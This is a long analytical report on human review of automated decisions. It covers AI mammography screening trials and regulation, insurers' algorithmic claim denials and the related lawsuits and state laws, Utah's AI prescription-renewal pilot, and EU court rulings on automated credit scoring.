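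The regulations deal with ionising radiation, so they apply to X-rays, CT scans and mammograms but not to MRI or ultrasound. Whether they cover a scan is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong report would do, because a missed tumour is just as dangerous on an MRI scan as on a CT scan.

### The exception for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy. This is diabetes-related damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness if untreated. A primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software gives a result without a clinician interpreting the pictures. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, which is for new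 kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market.

The FDA had evidence from a trial in primary care, where doctors would use the system. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten sites, and the software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and about 90% of those without it. The agency said when it announced its decision that health workers who don't normally deal with eye care could use the device, because it didn't need a clinician to interpret the images. Few primary care clinics have anyone who can read a retinal photograph, so without the software patients may not be examined at all.

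IDx-DR is also used for a narrow decision, which is whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist or repeat the test in a year. A specialist therefore examines the patients with a positive result, and a false positive leads to an unnecessary appointment. A false negative is worse, but the disease usually develops slowly enough that the next test may find it. Breast screening differs because the programme already employs radiologists. Removing them saves time but does not give women a test they would otherwise go without.

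### The FDA's refusal to exempt radiology software

In October 2025, the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to relax a different safeguard, the 510(k) review of new software before it goes on sale. It asked for a partial exemption for software that performs triage, detection, diagnosis or a combination of these. Manufacturers that already held a clearance for the same type of device could then have sold new products without another review.

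The American College of Radiology (ACR) explains that, under the petition's conditions, manufacturers could have supplied the device only to sites that trained their staff to use it. Qualified users would have been people who could interpret the images without it. Manufacturers would also have had to monitor their products after sale.

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. It had received more than 45 comments (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*), most of which opposed the petition (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

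One of the FDA's reasons was that an earlier clearance is weak evidence about a manufacturer's next product. The agency reviewed every submission it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance testing or its results, although many of the manufacturers already had an authorisation for similar software. The FDA also objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each manufacturer's plan for monitoring its product.

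The petition had argued that users, as licensed radiologists, would "readily" detect changes that affected a device's safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. In effect, it used the presence of a human reader as a reason to drop the review of the software. The FDA rejected this argument because the reader may not find out that an output was wrong until after it has led to a misdiagnosis.

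On a mammogram, cancer and harmless changes in the breast can look alike. A radiologist who sees a suspicious area calls the woman back for more images. If these are inconclusive, a doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy) for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in German screening without AI, radiologists recalled about 38 of every 1,000 women, about ten had a biopsy, and about six had cancer. So about 85% of recalls were false alarms, and about 40% of biopsies found no cancer, even after the extra imaging. A radiologist cannot be expected to know from the first images alone whether the software's mark is a true or a false positive.

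False negatives can take even longer to discover. If neither the software nor the radiologist spots the cancer, the woman gets a normal result. The mistake is discovered only if she develops symptoms or the next screening finds the cancer, perhaps two years later.

A radiologist would find it hard to notice even a large decline in the software's performance. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, of which 30 show cancer, and an update raises the share of cancers that the software misses from 10% to 20%. The software would then miss three more cancers a year. To notice the decline, the radiologist would have to find those three cancers unaided and recognise them as a pattern among thousands of normal images.

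A radiologist can still find a cancer that the software missed and dismiss a mark that is plainly wrong. But the FDA argues that finding errors in individual cases does not amount to checking whether the device works. As an alternative to the exemption, the agency pointed manufacturers to *predetermined change control plans*, which let them specify future updates in advance and then make them without a new submission each time.

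### MASAI: choosing which mammograms need two readers

Double reading is the standard of care for breast screening in Europe, according to MedTech Dive. The largest randomised trial of an alternative is MASAI, which tested in Sweden whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result.

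Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software assessed each mammogram first, sending the higher-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to see. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test screening without a radiologist.

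The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not find them, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grow after the mammogram, while others were already there when the radiologists read it. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (about 93 women).

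This 12% reduction could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, in this case 20%. The AI-supported method passed because the upper end of the interval was below that margin. A 20% margin is fairly generous, and a health service could reasonably ask for a narrower one before changing how it screens millions of women.

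Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a normal result, was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier report from the trial found 44% fewer screen readings with AI.

The sensitivity result needs careful interpretation. The figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, a difference of around 80, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Some may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to treatment she did not need. It is reassuring that the gain in sensitivity held for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue,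 and not for *in situ* cancers, which have not and may never do so. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, though Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively, without a statistical test.

### PRAIM: AI in routine German screening

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was more than four times as large. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists screened 463,094 women at 12 German sites. The researchers analysed 461,818 of them after removing cancellations and women with missing outcomes.

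The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if the radiologist had already called the examination normal. This design should limit automation bias, because radiologists formed their own opinion before seeing the alert.

Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues think they would otherwise have missed. Radiologists rejected the alert in the other 1,156 cases, and nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were correct. The FDA's point about true and false findings applies here too.

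Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6%. When they used AI, radiologists recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, although that difference could be due to chance.

These results are less reliable than the study's size suggests, because it did not assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The control group therefore received more of the examinations likely to show cancer.

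Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who the readers were and whether the software had tagged the images as normal. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the adjustment. They tried several other methods and got similar results. In a placebo analysis, where there should have been no effect, the difference was only 0.8%. This is good evidence that the adjustment worked, but the adjustment can correct only for factors the researchers identified, so some bias remains if radiologists also chose their software for other reasons connected with cancer.

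There are other reasons for caution about PRAIM's results. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. Vara funded the study, and some of its staff were among the authors. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. PRAIM's follow-up was also too short to count interval cancers, so MASAI provides better evidence on those.

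### Reporting normal mammograms without a radiologist

In both studies, people read every mammogram. In September 2026, Vara announced a European certification for software that can report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining mammograms. The certification is a CE mark, which allows a product onto the EU market. It was issued under the Medical Device Regulation in Class IIb, which is for medium- to high-risk devices. It covers only organised population screening, so the software cannot be used to clear a woman who has come in with a lump.

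This is a review of exceptions, and PRAIM gives some idea of what radiologists find in the cases the software would clear. The software tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or about one in 5,800. They also recalled 3,067 of these women, or 68 for each cancer found. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds reading each normal-tagged examination. If two radiologists each took that long, together they would spend about 126 hours reading for every cancer they found.

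Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened in the AI group if nobody had read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Screening would have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read every examination. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read.

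This argument for autonomous reporting is strong, but it is based only on cancers that radiologists found, and so omits any that both the software and the readers missed. The normal tag may also have made readers less careful. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 7,700 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and in about one in 4,300 when neither did. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not random, so the difference may be due to chance or selection. But if the tag did make readers less careful, the figures from the AI group understate what an attentive reader would find.

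The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, not the arrangement that the certification permits, in which no radiologist reads some examinations. The company has evidence that its software recognises normal mammograms well, but PRAIM only modelled the no-reader arrangement and did not trial it. The examinations left for radiologists would contain about 14 cancers per 1,000 instead of six, and the galaxy-sorting experiment suggests that the mix of cases can affect how accurately people judge them.

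Vara credits the certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks changes in the mammography equipment, system health, daily performance, and cancer detection and recall rates. If the figures move outside set limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full radiologist reading. The site's radiologists would then need enough spare time to take back more than half of their old workload, possibly at short notice.

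ATMON should respond quickly to a fault in a scanner, but a problem takes longer to show up in cancer detection rates. The typical site in PRAIM screened about 2,000 women a month and would have found about 12 cancers. A fall to nine in one month could easily be chance, so a moderate decline in detection might take many months to confirm.

Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the AI Act will require of AI in medical devices from August 2028. Whether ATMON satisfies Article 14 of the Act would depend on whom it alerts and what those people can do in response. Either way, monitoring a site's results is not human review of the mammograms that the software clears. A normal result from a mammogram that no person has read could also be a solely automated decision under the GDPR, if a court accepted that the result significantly affects the woman. The GDPR's stricter conditions for health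 data would then apply.

A CE mark lets Vara sell the product but does not require or entitle a screening programme to use it for autonomous triage. National guidelines decide that, and The Next Web reports that some of them forbid it. Vara estimates that about half of Germany's screening programme already uses its software. Eisemann and colleagues describe a binding national guideline there under which two radiologists read each examination independently, and they wrote that guidelines should define when AI-supported reading can replace this. Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately. In England, the Care Quality Commission's interpretation of the radiation rules appears to rule out autonomous reporting of mammograms.

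### Staged authorisation and the case for keeping a reader

In recommendations published on 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body set up by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, proposed giving AI more independence in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this staged authorisation to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the regulator would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice.

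According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the first hospitals would have to show that they were ready for the technology, and would apply extra risk controls while they gathered evidence. The Commission had earlier proposed a similar approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These systems would demonstrate their ability over time before taking on more complex work, much as health professionals do, according to pslhub's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*.

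For mammograms, the software might first write reports that nobody acts on, so that the hospital could compare them with the radiologists' own. In the next stage, it might report the clearest normal cases while radiologists checked a random sample. These stages would provide the evidence that PRAIM could not, because each would test the arrangement that patients would experience.

The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), but this does not amend the radiation regulations. The Care Quality Commission interprets those regulations to mean that software could not take the final step of reporting an X-ray alone unless the law changed. Public opinion may also be an obstacle. Henrietta Hughes, deputy chair of the Commission that made the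 recommendations, said patients wanted to know that AI "supports rather than replaces clinicians".

Radiologists' societies mostly argue that AI is less reliable in use than in testing. RSNA made this argument in February 2026, when it asked the FDA to reject Harrison.ai's petition. A fault in a scanner is usually obvious, but radiology software can miss a finding or put an urgent scan too low in the queue without any sign that it has failed. Its accuracy also depends on the patients, the scanners and the way a hospital works, and RSNA reports that many radiology practices have found that models do not perform as expected on their own patients. If software reads an image alone, no radiologist has a chance to find what it missed.

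Independent evidence supports the claim about changing performance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI in England's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software found 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, though its specificity was slightly lower. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed so much from the old that they had to recalibrate the software's threshold. If the software had been reporting alone, some women would have received results based on the wrong threshold before anyone corrected it.

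Radiologists have a professional interest in keeping this work, and the person who signs the report may be liable for an error that began with the software. But RSNA does not claim that having a radiologist read the images is enough. If the software fails without visible signs, the radiologist may miss the error too, as the FDA argued. RSNA therefore wants review before sale, local testing and a way for manufacturers and hospitals to report problems to the FDA. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) supports the British recommendations, and the college's president, Stephen Harden, singled out the monitoring of devices after hospitals start using them.

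## Insurance denials and prescriptions: decisions reserved for clinicians

In the United States, a physician must interpret every mammogram, normal or abnormal. Health insurers, by contrast, may often let software approve care, but a clinician must make any *adverse determination*, a decision to deny, delay or reduce care on medical grounds.

### How an insurer decides

US health insurers generally pay only for care that is *medically necessary*, meaning roughly that it suits the patient's condition and meets accepted medical standards. They may check this before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or when the bill arrives.

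When a doctor requests an MRI of a patient's knee, for example, the insurer compares the diagnosis and the doctor's notes with written criteria, such as whether the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The insurer approves the request if it meets the criteria. Otherwise, a nurse may ask for more information and then pass the case to a *medical director*, a physician who works for the insurer and can approve or deny the scan. The patient can appeal a denial.

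AI can extract facts from the notes, match them to the criteria or predict how long someone will need care, and it can take over much of the work that insurers already give to staff who may approve care but not deny it. At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that manages care after hospital stays, about 2,000 nurses, therapists and other coordinators work under this limit, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 122 medical directors decide the cases that the coordinators cannot approve.

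The one-sidedness makes sense because the two kinds of mistake mainly hurt different parties. The insurer pays for a wrong approval, so it has reason to look for those errors even without a law. A wrong denial mostly harms the patient and may even save the insurer money. An insurer that counted only its own costs would set *L*, the cost of a wrong denial in the threshold formula, close to zero and send almost no denials to a person. Wrong approvals also do some harm, since unnecessary surgery carries risks and raises premiums.

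### The Cigna suit and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", software that the insurer Cigna uses to check bills for tests and treatments that do not match the patient's diagnosis code. Policyholders sued that July. In Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that Cigna's doctors signed off on the resulting denials in batches, without opening patients' files. The plaintiffs say the doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

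At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the signatures are evidence only that a doctor released the denials. The doctors had the licence and the authority to overrule the software, but the process would still fail the British regulator's test for meaningful human involvement.

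Cigna disputes much of this. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple code matching, without AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures such as vitamin D screening. Cigna says it runs PxDx after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. Doctors can appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with an updated code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approve a denial.

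This reply is partly persuasive, because a doctor adds little to the software's answer if the only question is whether a code is on a list. But the code may not capture a patient's good reason for a test, and a reviewer would have to open the file to find it. Appeals are a weak substitute for that review. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, although that figure comes from insurance marketplace plans in general, not from Cigna.

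Cigna had also promised its members that a medical director would decide, and it argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the software. In March 2025 a federal judge rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that the promise did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached the same conclusion about a California statute that already reserved denials for licensed clinicians. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm.

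The judge had to assume the allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna broke the law. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, and found that three of the six plaintiffs' bills had never gone through PxDx. The case continues on the remaining claims. In August 2026 the two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other policyholders, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna's response would be due in January 2027. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

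### What state laws require of the reviewer

California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment, and it applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". It would therefore apply to a code-matching program like PxDx even if Cigna is right that the program is not AI. It works as follows:

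1. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other licensed health professional must decide.
2. That person must be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the request. A licence alone is not enough, so a dermatologist might not qualify to refuse heart surgery.
3. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances.
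4. The software must use the patient's own clinical information where applicable, and may not base its output solely on data about a group.
5. The insurer must review the tool's accuracy periodically and let the regulator inspect it.

A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime, according to the bill text (California Legislature, 2024). The law is less clear about whether software may approve care. It bars software only from adverse decisions, but it also allows only a clinician to determine medical necessity, as DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) notes. Read literally, the clinician requirement would cover approvals too.

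Other states set different requirements for the reviewer. Arizona's 2025 law requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Utah's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires a judgement separate from the AI's recommendation.

Iowa and Georgia have looser rules. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a survey for the insurance industry, Iowa lets insurers use AI for the initial review of a prior authorisation request, but not as the sole basis for a denial. A qualified reviewer makes the final decision, and the insurer must state its criteria in writing. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that Georgia requires a licensed provider to review and approve each denial, but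 expressly allows AI to take part in the decision.

If doctors did sign denials in batches at 1.2 seconds each, these rules would treat the practice differently:

| State | What the clinician must do | Would batch signing comply? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | No |
| Arizona | Review each denial individually and use independent judgement | No |
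| Utah | Reach a medical judgement separate from the AI's recommendation | Probably not |
| Georgia | Review and approve the denial | An insurer could argue that it does |
| Iowa | Make the final decision, with AI not the sole basis | An insurer could argue that it does |

A "sole basis" rule is weak because almost anything else can count as a second basis, including the insurer's own coverage policy. Iowa's rule also concerns prior authorisation, so it might not apply to a process like PxDx, which starts after treatment.

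None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. To enforce even the stricter ones, a regulator would need evidence of what the doctor did, such as records of which files were open and for how long. Some states instead require figures on denials. Maryland insurers must report their adverse decisions every quarter and state whether they used AI, as Silverboard and colleagues describe. The state can investigate a significant increase in these decisions, but the reports would not show how carefully anyone had read the files.

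In the summer of 2026, RISE counted 13 states with laws on AI in coverage decisions. Seven had passed theirs that year: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. The other six were Arizona, California, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Including Indiana's law on *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays a bill as though the doctor had provided a cheaper service, would bring the total to 14. Illinois's law also deals with downcoding, so counting only laws on denying care would give 12. Bills were still pending in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma. As of December 2026, the laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah are due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's in January 2028.

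State laws also leave out many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, and federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide federal Medicare benefits mainly to people over 65, follow federal rules instead.

### Medicare Advantage and the UnitedHealth suit

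Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Before an insurer issues a denial, a physician or other health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review it. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end the care because of that prediction alone. CMS declined to add further AI rules for 2026.

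The agency's example closely resembles an allegation against UnitedHealth. Patients and their families sued the company in November 2023, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment. The program, used by UnitedHealth's naviHealth subsidiary, estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on what happened to similar patients.

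One of the patients, Gene Lokken, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that he received physical therapy in early July and that the insurer did not cover his care after a denial, but it denies the central allegations.

UnitedHealth says that only medical directors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says the program is meant to help staff plan for the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment.

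But UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators use the program to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs the facility. At each check, the coordinator either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director. A prediction of a short stay could therefore lead a doctor to consider ending coverage sooner, even if the doctor never sees the prediction. The coordinator can choose another date, and an early check does not have to end in a denial. Still, a law that regulates only the final decision would not cover this influence.

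The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The patients can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, under which clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna suit, the insurer's promise of human review may matter more than any law on AI.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how its AI review board oversaw the program, and how it evaluated and paid its coordinators. The company does not have to disclose the source code. The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but the company changed its whole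 review process at the same time, and the rate does not show how many denials were wrong. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs must ask for class certification by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### WISeR: automated screening in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has required prior authorisation for relatively few services. CMS is testing wider use of prior authorisation in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

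In a CMS pilot, technology companies use AI to screen authorisation requests for services the agency considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes, nerve-stimulator implants and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. If providers do not request authorisation, their claims are reviewed before payment. Software can support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. After a refusal, the provider can resubmit the request as often as necessary. The pilot excludes emergency care.

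CMS pays each company a share of the spending it prevents, adjusted for the quality of its work. A company can therefore earn more if its clinicians refuse more requests. Requiring a clinician to make the decision does not remove that incentive, because the clinician works for the company.

### The case for automation

Insurers argue that automation mostly helps patients because most of its decisions are approvals. A patient whose request clearly meets the criteria gains nothing by waiting for a nurse to confirm it. In June 2025, dozens of insurers pledged to issue at least 80% of electronic prior authorisation approvals in real time by 2027, when the request includes the necessary records. They also said medical professionals would continue to review clinical denials.

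Their medical directors could benefit too. If software handles the clear approvals, doctors have more time for difficult cases. Written policies based on published research also save them from looking up the evidence each time, an argument Cigna makes in defence of PxDx. But an insurer can also use the time saved to employ fewer doctors, and the laws above don't prevent this as long as the remaining doctors actually carry out the required review.

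### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Prescribing also requires a licence, but here a wrong approval can directly injure the patient. In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions, under a state programme that relaxes some rules for companies testing AI.

The patient confirms their identity on a website, and a chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system is not allowed to handle controlled substances, start a new prescription or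 change a treatment plan.

Physician review decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the renewal goes out first and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, doctors check only a sample, which Fortune (2026) puts at 10%.

This is similar to the staged authorisation that a British commission has proposed for medical AI. Reports differ on the size of the first phase. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, puts it at 250 patients in total, while Fortune puts it at 250 renewals for each category of medicine. With 192 drugs, a total of 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, so doctors might never see how the system handles some of them.

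Even 250 cases without a dangerous error would be limited evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, 120 of every 10,000 renewals would be dangerous. Reviewing a 10% sample would catch about 12 of them, and if the review comes afterwards, the patients would already have received the medicine.

In May 2026, when the pilot was still in its first phase, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They disagreed with the other 9%, or about 6% of all cases, and without their review those renewals would have gone to a pharmacy. Some disagreements may have been minor. The sample was small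 and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state's AI office has started an independent review.

Supporters cite doctor shortages, especially in rural areas, and the cost of an appointment. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment may also come to harm. Doctronic says a renewal almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

Critics worry that people with addictions could manipulate the chatbot, or that it could miss a drug interaction or a subtle symptom that a doctor would notice (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). The ban on controlled substances reduces the first risk but not the second. The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them (Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026)), and the state's medical licensing board asked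 for its suspension. The AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*), which was true of the first phase but does not address objections to the later ones.

Doctronic's founders hope to add some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, if the system proves safe. That would be a significant change, because a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug when the AI renews a prescription, but would not have done so when it issues a new one.

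## Lending: the right to have a refusal reconsidered by a person

A lender in the EU can often let software refuse a loan, as long as the applicant can then ask for a person to reconsider the decision. In California, by contrast, a health insurer needs a clinician's decision before it can refuse care on medical grounds.

### From application to decision

Someone who applies online for a €2,000 loan tells the lender their income, housing costs and existing debts. The lender usually adds data from a credit agency, which keeps records of how people have repaid in the past. A statistical model turns the data into a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, based on how similar people have behaved. The lender's software compares the score with a cut-off, and most applicants get an answer within minutes.

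The cut-off depends on how much the lender could gain or lose. Suppose it earns €150 if the borrower repays and loses €1,200 if the borrower defaults. Lending is then profitable, on average, only if the chance of default is below about 11%. If an employee spends €25 worth of time on the file, that uses up a sixth of the profit on a repaid loan, which is the main reason lenders automate small loans.

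It also explains why few lenders would check their refusals unprompted. If the software wrongly refuses someone whose real chance of default is 5%, the lender gives up an expected profit of €82.50. At €25 per check, reviewing refusals pays only if at least about 30% of them are such mistakes. The calculation leaves out the applicant's loss, as it did for insurers' denials. Lenders rarely discover their wrong refusals, because they never see whether the people they turned away would have repaid.

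### SCHUFA: whose decision is a credit score?

Often one company calculates the credit score and another refuses the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies scores to lenders and other businesses. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose her data and erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

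If that argument had succeeded, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of her score. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had decided nothing. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions would have applied, if at all, only to the lender, which generally would not know how the score was calculated and so could not explain it.

The CJEU avoided this by treating the score itself as the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR has three conditions, and the court found that the score met all of them:

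1. There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. Automated processing alone must produce it. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

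The third condition limits the ruling because a score counts as a decision only if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the court did not say how strongly. A lender that combines the score with its own records and often lends to people with low scores could argue that the agency made no decision. The court also did not ban scoring. An agency can still rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22, with the accompanying safeguards, although the German court doubted that Germany's scoring statute was an adequate legal basis.

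The ruling does more to help applicants get an explanation than to help them get a loan, because a person at the credit agency can correct a score but only the lender can reverse a refusal.

### What explanation the applicant can demand

In February 2025 the court considered what an agency must tell people. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy, contrary to the assessment.

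The CJEU found in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person assessed by a credit agency's automated system has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the agency used. The court tied this to the right to contest an automated decision, which is hard to use without knowing the reasons for the decision.

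An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave her on each factor and a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule over a year. The CJEU, however, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the agency could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If an applicant learns that she would have passed without one unpaid bill, she knows to check that bill first.

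Agencies can still claim trade secrecy, but they must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides. A national law that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake conflicts with the GDPR.

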